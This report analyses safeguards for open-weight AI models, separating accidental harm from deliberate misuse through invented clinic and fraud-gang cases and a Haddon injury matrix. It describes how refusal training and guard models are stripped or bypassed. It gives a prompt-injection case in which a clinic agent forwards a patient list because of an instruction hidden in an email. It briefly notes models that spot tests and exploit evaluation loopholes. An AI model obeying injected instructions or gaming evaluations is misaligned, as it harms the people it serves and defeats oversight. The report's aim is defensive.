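# Accidental harm and deliberate misuse in the design of safeguards for open-weight AI models

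## Open-weight models and the difference between accident and misuse

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose learned parameters, the weights, are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. Companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai in China and Amazon in the United States publish such models, and a hospital, a student and a criminal can all use the same files. Some users will cause harm by mistake and others on purpose. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or reduce such harm, whether in the model, around it or in the wider world. Designers of safeguards have to decide which users to have in mind, because a measure that protects a well-meaning user from an error may do nothing to stop someone who intends harm. Injury prevention, a branch of public health, has faced the same problem for decades, since a poisoning or a shooting can be an accident, an assault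 or a suicide.

### Weights, fine-tuning and two common safeguards

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) puts the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, at 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about three terabytes, too much for a home computer but within reach of any company that rents servers.

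To set a model's weights, the developer trains it on text, measuring how badly it predicts each next token and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇L(*w*), where L is the error on the examples and η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital can fine-tune a model on discharge letters so that it writes them, and the arithmetic is the same if the examples are scam letters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones beside them.

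Developers also use fine-tuning for safety. In refusal training, they fine-tune the model on examples of harmful requests answered with polite refusals, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Open models vary in how strong this tendency is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few cybersecurity tasks in its tests, and that testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

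A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that reads each request before the main model gets it and each answer before the user does, and blocks what it classes as dangerous. Whoever runs the system can delete the guard model without affecting the main model, so its value depends on who that is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, concedes that anyone with the weights can trivially switch off such add-ons. It recommends them anyway because they still help against "accidental misuse", deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers something to build on.

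### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can log and filter requests, ban a customer, or quickly change the model. These measures all depend on control over access, as AISI points out. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up that control permanently.

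The first safeguard lost when a model's weights are released is central monitoring. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer cannot see what they do with it or trace a harmful result back to a user. Tse and colleagues list this among the misuse risks, but it matters just as much for accidents, because the developer can see neither a fraudster using the model nor a hospital getting bad answers from it. When customers use an open model through a hosting company, that company can still keep logs.

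The main attraction of open weights, and the main worry, is that anyone can modify them freely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fine-tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, which a large developer might not bother with. The same access lets people train away a model's refusals. In both cases, people can publish the modified copy, called a derivative, for others to download. Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service, and customers have used it to override guardrails, but the company can shut the service down.

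Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual offenders, but a determined person will find a copy that someone saved earlier. The operator of a closed model can also replace a faulty version for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

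Open-weight does not mean open source, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Most people who download a model therefore cannot check what data it was trained on.

### How capable and how widely used open models are

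The best open models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on an index of general capability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grew after that only because time passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is longer.

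General capability is a loose guide to danger, so estimates for particular hazards are more useful, and the best ones are for cybersecurity. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and on attacks against simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model tested, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and a closed model almost seven months older on that network. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the results could err in either direction. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably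 the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

By October the research group Epoch AI had measured a newer open model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on the group's cybersecurity index against 171 for the leading closed models, which puts it six to seven months behind. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch and AISI measured the gap differently, so their results don't show that it has widened. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the two closed models that had alarmed cybersecurity agencies in April, score 162 and 165 on the index. In July AISI had declined to predict whether open models would repeat that jump, and by October GLM-5.3 had come close to doing so.

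The figure also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average overall lag of four months for early 2026. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not available for training. Public scores probably overstate the abilities of open models somewhat. Even with a lag of eight to ten months, an ability that appears in a closed model reaches an open one, which anyone can modify, within about a year.

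Hardware requirements limit the misuse of open models less than one might expect. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk of their misuse comes mostly from well-resourced groups. That is true of a model with three trillion parameters. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, and models that capable are enough for many kinds of harm.

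It is much harder to establish how many people use open models, because nobody can count what runs on private machines. Some of this use is entirely offline. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and needs no signal. Low prices also attract both legitimate users and hackers. At advertised rates, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

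### A clinic and a fraud gang

Two invented cases illustrate the difference between accident and misuse. In the first, a small clinic wants help with its paperwork but isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company, so its staff download an open model and run it on a machine in the building. They fine-tune it on several thousand of the clinic's own letters and replies to patients. In every example, someone asks for something and gets it. The fine-tuned model writes better letters, but nobody notices that it has also become less likely to refuse requests, a side effect that researchers have produced with harmless training data. The clinic then puts the model behind a chat window on its website. A patient asks whether to double a dose of blood thinner, and the model confidently says yes. The original model would have declined to answer and told the patient to call a doctor.

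A fraud gang downloads the same model in the same week. The gang wants messages in six languages that pass for a bank's, and a chat partner that keeps victims talking. The unmodified model can do much of this, since a polite note asking a customer to confirm a payment looks like ordinary office work. Where the model refuses, the gang fine-tunes the refusals away or finds a version from which someone else has already removed them.

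The developer sees at most two downloads. Both groups have fine-tuned the model and now have a version that refuses less than the original. The groups differ in what they wanted, but the two files might be hard to tell apart on inspection.

### Defining the two kinds of harm

*Accidental harm* is harm that nobody using or modifying the model intended, including harm through carelessness. *Deliberate misuse* is use of a model by someone who intends the harm or knowingly accepts it in pursuit of another goal. For example, extortionists who lock up a hospital's computers for ransom knowingly accept harm, because they know some patients will suffer even though they might prefer that none did.

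This section uses the definition of harm in the AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: somebody experiences harm, or the potential for it, in direct connection with the behaviour of an AI system. A burglar who once asked a chatbot for a recipe has not misused AI, because the burglary has no direct connection with the chatbot's behaviour. CSET's definition does not include intent, so intent has to be considered separately.

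Accidental harm is a kind of outcome, while deliberate misuse is a kind of conduct, which may not cause any harm. If the gang sends ten thousand messages and nobody replies, there has been misuse but no loss. A single outcome can also involve both carelessness and deliberate misuse, as when a hobbyist publishes a model with its refusals removed, thinking only of fiction writers, and the gang then uses it. A safeguard could have worked on either the hobbyist or the gang.

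Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish three intentions: to use a model, to modify it, and to do harm with it. The clinic intends to use and modify the model. A gang member who only asks it for well-phrased letters intends to use it and to do harm, but not to modify it. Modifying a model counts as tampering only if the purpose is to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities. The clinic therefore has not tampered with its model, although the model's refusals are now weaker. A rule against tampering would cover neither the clinic nor the gang member.

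### How existing classifications record intent

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathers 777 descriptions of AI risks from 43 earlier documents and codes them by cause. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is unexpected. An expected outcome need not be a wanted one, so the case of the hospital extortionists counts as intentional, as it does under the definition of deliberate misuse. The coders recorded intent as each document presented it, without guessing, and used "Other" for risks where intent was unclear or could go either way. They coded 35% of the risks as intentional, 37% as unintentional and 27% as other.

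In the cross-tabulation, among risks that arise after a model's deployment, those that people cause intentionally make up 17% of the whole collection, those that AI systems cause unintentionally make up 18%, and those that people cause unintentionally make up 4%. This literature mostly describes people causing harm on purpose and AI systems causing it by mistake. It gives little space to cases like the clinic's, where competent staff did something reasonable and broke a safeguard. The percentages count descriptions in documents and don't measure how often harm occurs, but they suggest which risks writers on AI have focused on.

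Tse and colleagues sort the risks of open release into misuse and accidents. Under misuse they list the developer's loss of visibility, lower barriers for well-resourced malicious actors, the ease of tampering, and the lack of enforceable labels on AI-generated content. Under accidents they list the unintended loss of safety training during fine-tuning, as in the clinic's case, and the spread of a base model's flaws into everything that other developers build on it. The division is sensible but does not follow intent very closely, because it is based partly on who people usually worry about with each problem. Loss of visibility also makes it harder to respond to accidents, and the flaws that spread include weaknesses that cause harm only if an attacker exploits them. Their phrase "accidental misuse" also blurs the distinction. Under the definitions above, misuse is always deliberate, so the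 guard model prevents accidental harm in such a case.

Injury statistics classify intent more strictly. The tenth revision of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* records both how an injury happened and the intent behind it. A fatal poisoning with the same opioid gets the code X42 if it was an accident, X62 if it was self-harm, X85 if another person administered the drug as an assault, and Y12 if the intent is undetermined. "Undetermined" is a separate category for cases where the available information does not allow a medical or legal authority to choose between accident, self-harm and assault. These codes let the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention count all overdose deaths together and break them down by intent when that matters for prevention.

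A category for undetermined intent works only if people use it. Under American guidelines for hospital records, coders enter an injury as accidental when the chart doesn't mention intent, which raises the count of accidents. They use "undetermined" only when a clinician has written that intent could not be determined. The MIT repository puts risks with no specified intent in "Other", along with risks that can arise either way. Neither practice carries over easily to open models, where the developer has no logs and an investigator may have only a harmful output and a copy of the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that it can be difficult to tell legitimate from malicious use once weights are public. An accurate count of harm from open models would need a large category for undetermined intent, and a safeguard that works only after someone has established intent will often come too late.

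### Hard cases

Researchers who remove a model's refusals for lawful work are the easiest of the awkward cases to classify. AISI's testers continued past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals to measure a danger, and Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned open models for biological and cyber misuse to estimate how much risk a release would add. These people intend to defeat a safeguard but not to cause harm, so their work is not deliberate misuse. If the modified weights later leak and someone else uses them in an attack, the leak is an accident and the attack is misuse.

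Recklessness is harder to classify as accident or misuse. Suppose a start-up founder builds a counselling app on an open model. The founder has read that fine-tuning can weaken refusals but skips the test that would show whether it has, and turns off the guard model because it slows the replies. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code makes finer distinctions than "accident" and "on purpose". It distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, and describes a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Under the definitions above, the founder's case is still an accident, though close to misuse, because the founder accepts a risk of harm and hopes to avoid it, while the extortionists accept the harm itself. That classification is defensible as a matter of blame but less suited to designing safeguards, because the founder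 disabled the guard model as readily as the extortionists would have, whereas the clinic would have left it on.

A user who asks a model for help with self-harm intends the harm, so the case meets the definition of deliberate misuse, but hardly anyone would want to class that person with a fraud gang. Injury statisticians put self-harm in a separate category, which makes sense here because the person the safeguard should protect may also try to get round it. It also matters a great deal who operates the model. The clinic controls the safeguards in its own chat window and wants them to work, whereas a user who has downloaded the model to a laptop has sole control of them. The term "deliberate misuse" does not distinguish between these situations.

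Sometimes a model causes harm that no human intended but that looks more like the pursuit of a goal than a slip. Under the definition, this harm is accidental. Bengio and colleagues similarly class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Slattery and colleagues, by contrast, allow an AI system itself to be the intentional party, and 4% of their entries describe AI systems that cause harm intentionally after deployment. Their scheme grew out of an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which separated AI that becomes dangerous "independently" from AI that is dangerous on purpose or by mistake. A separate category is useful in practice because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations,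 so a check that would catch the clinic's weakened refusals might miss a fault of this sort. A division based only on human intent has to class such a fault as an accident, which suggests that the model will behave the same way when someone tests for it.

The two-way split fails most plainly when an attacker hijacks an innocent person's agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks an agent to sort the morning's messages, and the agent follows an instruction that a stranger has hidden in one of them to forward the patient list to a certain address. The receptionist is the user and intended no harm, so the definition makes the harm accidental, even though the stranger planned it. If we count the stranger as a user too, because the hidden text steers the model, the event becomes deliberate misuse. That puts the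 blame in the right place but ignores who is able and willing to remove the safeguards, which matters for prevention. The stranger has no access to the clinic's machine and so cannot switch off its guard model or fine-tune its weights. The receptionist could ask to have the guard model removed but has good reason to keep it.

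## Injury prevention before, during and after the harmful event

Deciding who was to blame when a stranger hijacks a receptionist's agent does little to prevent the next case. William Haddon, an American physician who led the national road safety agency and later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, took much the same view of car crashes in the 1960s. He treated an injury as a process that people can interrupt at several points, and he wanted them to choose the point that would prevent the most damage. His method covers both accidental and deliberate harm, so it suits open-weight models, though it needs some adapting.

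### Injury as a transfer of energy

Early accident researchers mostly looked for failings in the people involved. Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), credits Hugh De Haven with a better starting point. In 1942 De Haven published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. The body can take a very large force for a very short time, so how a person lands matters as well as how fast. De Haven's work showed that most people who died in car crashes would have lived, often unhurt, if their cars had protected them properly.

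Haddon wanted to study injuries as epidemiologists study infections, in terms of a host (the person who gets hurt), an agent and an environment. Strictly, an agent is something without which a particular kind of damage cannot happen, such as the parasite in malaria. John Gordon, who proposed the comparison with infection in 1949, treated a loose floorboard as the equivalent of a germ, but people can fall without one. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson identified the agent as energy, and Haddon independently reached the same conclusion three months later. A body suffers damage when it receives mechanical, thermal, chemical, electrical or radiant energy in amounts or at rates it cannot withstand. Drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning fit this account less well, because the agent interferes with the body's own energy exchange, as does frostbite, which results from a lack of heat.

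Energy usually needs a carrier. Haddon called an inanimate carrier a vehicle (a power line, a hot rivet, a moving car) and a living one a vector, such as the mosquito in malaria. The distinction between the agent (the energy) and its carrier matters because many measures act only on the carrier. Haddon's examples of carriers include wild animals, spears and assassins, so a person can be a carrier in this scheme.

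### Three phases and ten strategies

Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, divide the injury process into pre-event, event and post-event phases, and use polio to explain them. Before there was a vaccine, people tried to keep children away from swimming pools during epidemics. This was a pre-event measure because it lowered the chance of exposure to the virus. Vaccination works in the event phase, preventing paralysis when a child is exposed. Post-event measures keep the patient alive and restore movement. On the road, pre-event measures include separate routes for heavy trucks, event measures include seat belts and signposts that give way when a car hits them, and post-event measures include ambulances and surgeons.

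Haddon arranged the phases and factors in a grid, now known as the Haddon matrix. One of his worked examples is an industrial machine that can trap a worker's hand.

| Phase | Human | Vehicle (the machine) | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Train workers to avoid injury | Shield the moving parts | Supervise the work better |
| Event | Do not hire people who injure easily | Fit an automatic shutoff and alarm | Provide alarms for other people to set off |
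| Post-event | Teach workers what to do when injured | Fit a release that frees the hand | Provide emergency care and rehabilitation |

A measure belongs to the phase in which it takes effect. A smoke detector is an event-phase measure, even though builders install it years before any fire, because it does nothing until there is smoke. The entry about hiring is in the event row because fragile bones matter only once the machine has caught someone. The matrix helps people find options, but they should reject some of them, and following the hiring entry might well be illegal today.

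Haddon thought a second tool was in many respects better. He first published it in 1970 under the title "On the Escape of Tigers", and Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies*, developed it further. By 1980 he had extended the ten strategies from energy to hazards of every kind:

1. Prevent the creation of the hazard (do not produce plutonium).
2. Reduce the amount of it (put less lead in paint).
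3. Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists (bolt the roof of a mine).
4. Change the rate of release or where it goes (fit brakes or a shutoff valve).
5. Separate the hazard from people in time or space (evacuate a town).
6. Put a material barrier between them (wear surgical gloves).
7. Change the hazard's basic qualities (set the slats of a crib so close that they cannot strangle a child).
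8. Make people or things more resistant (immunise them).
9. Start to counter the damage already done (dig out trapped miners).
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate (rebuild after an earthquake).

Haddon held that these ten strategies cover every possible measure against any hazard in the environment, from oil spills to governments that wage war. He claimed only that they help people identify and compare options, and said each case still needs a decision on its own merits. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, find the first strategy especially useful because it makes people question whether a hazard has to exist. Manufacturers could, for instance, stop making certain handguns or dangerous toys. The equivalent for an open model would be to never train a particular ability into it.

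### Why the most prominent cause can be the wrong target

Baker and Haddon cite American studies in which between half and three-quarters of the drivers who died in crashes they had apparently started had been drinking. They call alcohol probably the most important human factor leading up to serious crashes, but they object to choosing measures by the relative importance of the causes. Psychological factors may start many crashes, for example, but psychological screening of drivers would not necessarily save many lives. Priority should go to the measures that most reduce losses, and a measure aimed at a minor cause, or at no particular cause, can easily reduce them more than one aimed at the main cause.

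People can sometimes prevent harm without knowing its cause. Haddon points out that pasteurising milk protects those who drink it even if nobody knows which germs it contained. Evacuating people who live near a burning chemical plant works before anyone has identified the fumes. He also argued that officials who concentrate on individuals' mistakes end up blaming the victims, and he accused carmakers of exploiting this for years to avoid building safer cars.

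Baker and Haddon briefly apply the argument to intent. They write that airbags and well-designed guardrails can save lives in crashes started by "intoxicated, inexperienced, or suicidal drivers", as well as in those started by a burst tyre or an icy road. They give no figures for suicidal drivers, and airbags were still in field tests in 1974, so their argument rests on mechanics. A guardrail absorbs the force of a car in the same way whatever the driver intended. The argument also depends on an unstated condition, that the driver cannot remove the guardrail first. A driver heading for the edge of the road has a few seconds and no tools, whereas someone with a copy of an open model has unlimited time to remove its safeguards.

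### Ranking the options

Haddon's two tools help planners find options but don't rank them, so Carol Runyan, an injury researcher at the University of North Carolina, added a third dimension to the matrix for choosing among them. Planners first decide how much weight to give effectiveness, cost, freedom, equity, stigma, the preferences of the people affected, and feasibility, and then judge every option on each. Some of these values need further definition. Equity, for example, can mean treating everyone alike, as when a law requires childproof packaging on all poisons, or giving more to people at greater risk, as when a town hands out free smoke detectors in poor districts. Runyan recommends considering feasibility last, because planners who start with it reject good ideas too early.

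One way to combine the judgements is a weighted sum,

V = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is an option's score on value *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that value. The sum can mislead when some of the people whom a measure affects mean harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner gives effectiveness a weight of 5, freedom 3 and low cost 2, and scores each option out of 10. The planner first considers a rule that anyone who fine-tunes a model must test its refusals again. Against the fraud gang the rule is useless (0), though unintrusive (8) and fairly cheap (6), for a total of 36. A one-day delay on bank payments to new recipients might score 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 33. The useless rule comes out ahead. A planner can avoid this by first dropping every option that falls below some minimum of effectiveness. For the clinic, the same rule might score 7 on effectiveness and 71 in total, so a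 single score covering both groups would hide the most important fact about it.

### Applications to attacks and to automated vehicles

The framework covered deliberate harm early on. Haddon's 1973 paper included four case studies, on broken hips in old people, burns, drownings, and mob damage to the White House. According to PRB, a population research organisation, most health scientists had agreed by the 1990s that some of the methods used against unintentional injury could also reduce violence. However, the matrix has no row or column for intent, so anyone who applies it to an attack has to decide where to put the attacker.

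The most direct solution is to treat the attacker as a carrier. NPAIHB's *Haddon Matrix Applied to the Problem of Workplace Violence*, a teaching example from a tribal health organisation in the north-western United States, classes the victim as the host and lists weapons and the assailant together under agent, vehicle and vector. Before an assault, an employer can act on the assailant by monitoring volatile staff or teaching clients to manage their anger. The matrix lists metal detectors and bulletproof shields under the physical environment, and these work even if the assailant still intends harm.

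*Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* (Yan and Yu, 2019) applies the matrix to bombings on underground railways. Yan and Yu selected 111 attacks between 1970 and 2017 from a terrorism database and presented them to nine experts at a Chinese military medical academy, who filled in the matrix by discussion and majority approval. The experts grouped the terrorists with the medical staff, so the bomber's determination and the ambulance crew's training count as the same kind of factor. They defined the event as lasting from the explosion until medical work at the scene finished. The recommendations concern first-aid kits, drills, radio links and traffic jams, because the aim was to treat casualties better, not to stop bombers. Intent still affected the scale of harm to plan for. Suicide attacks were only 9 of the 111 but caused 136 of the 250 recorded deaths, so Yan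 and Yu want medical drills to pay special attention to them.

Salio, Pirisi and colleagues (2022) moved the event further from the attack in *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response*. They used the matrix to plan trauma posts, the first places where trained medical staff treat people wounded in a conflict. Ten experts listed 148 elements and sorted them into the matrix. Their event phase runs from the opening of a trauma post to its closure or relocation, so one event could include hundreds of attacks. Salio and colleagues also tried what they call a reverse matrix on the preparations for opening a post, which exposed gaps in the evidence. Both panels in effect defined the event as the part of the problem that medical services control. Neither study tested whether services that use such a matrix save more lives, so they are evidence that the matrix can organise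 planning for attacks, but not that it reduces the harm.

For automated vehicles, researchers changed the columns instead. A first version, for cars that need a human driver on standby, split each factor into a conventional and an autonomous part. A later version, for cars that drive themselves, has six columns: the human, the vehicle's software, its hardware, the communications network, the road, and the social environment. The researchers combined it with the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which each layer of protection has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. They worried about uses that designers had not imagined. Engineers designed early airbags for adult men, for example, and the bags killed children and short women in the front seat. The researchers list both hackers who want to cause trouble and travellers who block messages to protect their privacy as threats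 to the communications network, and both leave the same hole in it.

### A matrix for open-weight models

There seems to be no published Haddon matrix for AI models, so the one below is original. No expert panel has vetted it, and its entries are illustrations. The nearest published schemes classify where harm comes from, while Haddon's matrix sorts what people could do about it. Slattery and colleagues record whether a risk arises before or after deployment, with no separate phase for what happens after the harm. CSET has used reports of real incidents to sort the ways deployment leads to harm into six groups.

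Energy corresponds here to *hazardous capability in use*, which is the model's ability to produce something damaging when somebody uses it. Weights on a disk harm nobody until then, much as a boulder on a ledge harms nobody until it falls. Capability in use also meets the strict test for an agent, but only because harm here means harm directly connected with a model's behaviour. If the gang wrote its letters by hand, the fraud would fall outside that definition. Gibson's claim about energy is stronger, since no impact can break a leg without energy.

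The vehicle is the weights, every derivative of them, and the software that runs them. The host is the person who could be harmed, such as the patient who asks about blood thinner or the bank customer who gets the gang's message. The environment is everything else, including websites that distribute models, email providers, banks, pharmacies, laws and office rules.

The people who run the model are harder to place. Haddon's machine example puts supervision in the environment column, so the clinic's staff belong there too. They are like factory managers, who decide how the machine runs and want nobody to get hurt. The gang is a vector and belongs with the vehicle, for the same reason that NPAIHB's matrix puts the assailant beside the weapon. So two groups that fine-tune the same model in the same week end up in different columns.

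In the table, the event begins when someone sends the model the request that leads to the harm and ends when the patient has swallowed the double dose or the money has left the account. Developers train refusals into a model before release, but refusals take effect only when a request arrives, so they count as event-phase measures, like the smoke detector.

| Phase and factor | Clinic | Fraud gang | Do the entries differ? |
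|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event, host | Warn patients not to take dosing advice from a chat window | Warn customers that a perfectly written message can be fake | No |
| Pre-event, vehicle or vector | Build refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning | Build refusals that resist deliberate removal; arrest or deter the gang | **Yes** |
| Pre-event, environment | Test the fine-tuned model before patients can use it | Take down derivatives that people publish for fraud | **Yes** |
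| Event, host | Patient checks the dose with a pharmacist | Customer rings the bank on a known number | No |
| Event, vehicle or vector | Model refuses, or guard model blocks the answer | Little that lasts, since the gang controls both | **Yes** |
| Event, environment | Chat software passes dosing questions to a nurse | Email provider filters the message; bank delays the payment | **In part** |
| Post-event, host | Treat the bleeding | Refund and support the victim | No |
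| Post-event, vehicle or vector | Withdraw the model and install a corrected one | Seize the gang's machines; other copies survive | **Yes** |
| Post-event, environment | Tell other clinics that use the same derivative | Share the gang's account details among banks and police | **In part** |

The differences between the two cases depend much more on the column than on the phase. The host entries match in all three phases, because a patient and a bank customer both need a warning, a second opinion and help afterwards, and neither has any reason to resist them. All three vehicle entries differ because the clinic, unlike the gang, wants the model's safeguards to work and will install a better version if it hears of one. In the environment column, the two partial matches use the same kind of barrier or report but need different people to operate it. The clinic can route dosing questions to a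 nurse itself, but in the gang's case someone outside the gang has to do the filtering.

The exact pattern depends on which column the gang is placed in. Yan and Yu's arrangement, which considers attackers and responders together, would move some of the differences into the human column and make the pattern less tidy. The differences would remain, because they arise from who controls the model and whether that person wants the safeguard to work. The pattern also depends on the example. A fraud gang needs abilities that every office assistant needs, so no developer could leave them out of the weights. If the example were someone seeking help with a biological weapon, the pre-event entry for the vehicle could include removing the dangerous knowledge before training, which would be a more durable safeguard.

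The clinic's half of the table is plausible. RISE's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranks chatbot misuse as the top health technology hazard of 2026, partly because of growing evidence that chatbots can give unsafe medical guidance. ECRI's definition of "misuse" includes clinicians and patients looking something up in good faith, so most of it would count as accidental harm in this report.

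### Where the comparison with energy breaks down

A moving car has kinetic energy ½*mv*², which dissipates as the car stops and cannot injure anyone again. Model weights are not used up by copying or use. The gang's copy leaves the clinic's intact, and a model that has written ten thousand fraudulent messages can write the next one just as well. Halving the number of downloads therefore does not halve the hazard, since one remaining copy can supply everyone. Model misuse also has no equivalent of De Haven's thresholds. Engineers can measure how quickly a body can stop without injury, but nobody has a unit for how much persuasion a bank customer can withstand.

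Infection is a better comparison on this point because germs multiply and a health service cannot recall them. Haddon also took the idea of host and agent from infection. The comparison is imperfect because weights, unlike germs, do not copy themselves. People copy them, for reasons that a law or a website's rules can influence. Haddon's later version of the ten strategies covers microorganisms as well as energy, so the strategies apply to open models better than the physics does.

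Copying affects when the strategies are available. The first four limit a hazard's creation, amount and release. For a model, that means deciding not to train an ability, training less of it, keeping the weights private or widening access in stages. Once the weights are public, nobody can apply any of the four to that model, although a hosting company can still limit what its own customers do. The seventh strategy, changing the hazard's basic qualities, includes refusal training. The developer must do this before release, and anyone with the weights can undo it. The other five (separation, barriers, resistance, early response and repair) remain available indefinitely, mostly to people other than the developer.

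Haddon's phases describe a single event, but a release can lead to many. Suppose it leads to *n* harmful events with an average loss of *L*, and a safeguard prevents a share *r* of the loss. If a developer adds the safeguard once, before release, at a cost *C*, it prevents more loss than it costs when *C* < *rnL*. For a bank that pays a cost *c* in every case, the condition is *c* < *rL*, which does not depend on *n*. The case for expensive precautions before release therefore depends heavily on *n*, which nobody can observe when models run on private machines. The value of *r* probably also differs between the clinic and the gang.

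The phases also overlap when many events are in progress. When the first customer reports a false message to the bank, that customer's case is already in the post-event phase, but a warning the bank sends the same afternoon is a pre-event measure for everyone the gang has not yet reached. The clinic's report to other clinics works the same way. Injury researchers know this pattern from repeat offenders, since punishing a drunk driver after one crash is also an attempt to prevent the next.

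The least settled question is when the event begins. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues observe in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that risks can come from failures in design and development, in release, in deployment or in what people later do with the output. The event could begin at any of these points. If it begins at release, the clinic tests its fine-tuned model during the event, not before it. If it begins at modification, the test is still part of the event, and a gang that uses the model as published never has an event at all. Counting from use avoids both problems, and use is the only one of these three starting points that involves a patient or a bank customer. A developer deciding whether to publish has good reason to count from release instead, because release is the developer's last chance to prevent every later event at once.

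## Protection that works by itself and protection that needs cooperation

If a developer removes a danger before release, the patient or the bank customer does not have to do anything afterwards. Injury researchers have long preferred this kind of protection. Baker and Haddon call it passive, meaning that it works without individual cooperation, and recommend it over active protection wherever it is feasible. Purifying a city's water, for example, protects even the households that would ignore an order to boil it. Haddon used the same terms in the title of an editorial that year, "Strategy in preventive medicine: passive versus active approaches to reducing human wastage".

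### How often someone has to act

Nearly every measure needs someone to act, so the distinction is one of degree. Some measures need action once per product, as when a carmaker fits an air bag. Others need it at every use, as when a driver fastens a seat belt or a parent closes a medicine bottle. The most demanding need constant attention, as when an adult watches a toddler beside a pond.

Frequency matters because each occasion is another chance to lapse. A person who remembers a precaution with probability *p* each time has a chance of *p*ⁿ of getting through *n* occasions without a lapse. A driver who remembers the belt 99 times in 100 and makes two trips a day has less than one chance in a thousand of getting through a year without forgetting it. Few trips end in a crash, so a forgotten belt is usually harmless, whereas a single lapse beside the pond can be enough to cause harm. The benefit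 of belts depends on the share of people wearing one when a crash happens.

The same measure can be passive for one person and active for another. A child-resistant cap requires nothing from the child, but a parent has to close it. How people use a device also matters. In 1980 General Motors introduced an automatic belt that hung from the car door and closed around the occupant when the door shut. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review that the US Congress requested, people almost always unlatched this belt to get out, so it worked like an ordinary manual belt.

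### Persuasion, buzzers and interlocks

Seat belts became standard in the front seats of American cars in 1964, but few people wore them. Campaigners tried persuasion first. In the most careful test, researchers showed belt messages to households on one of a community's two television cables but not to those on the other. They then watched drivers from both groups to see whether they wore belts, rather than asking them. Baker and Haddon report that belt use did not rise, even though the messages were professionally made and ran many times. A national version would have cost about seven million dollars.

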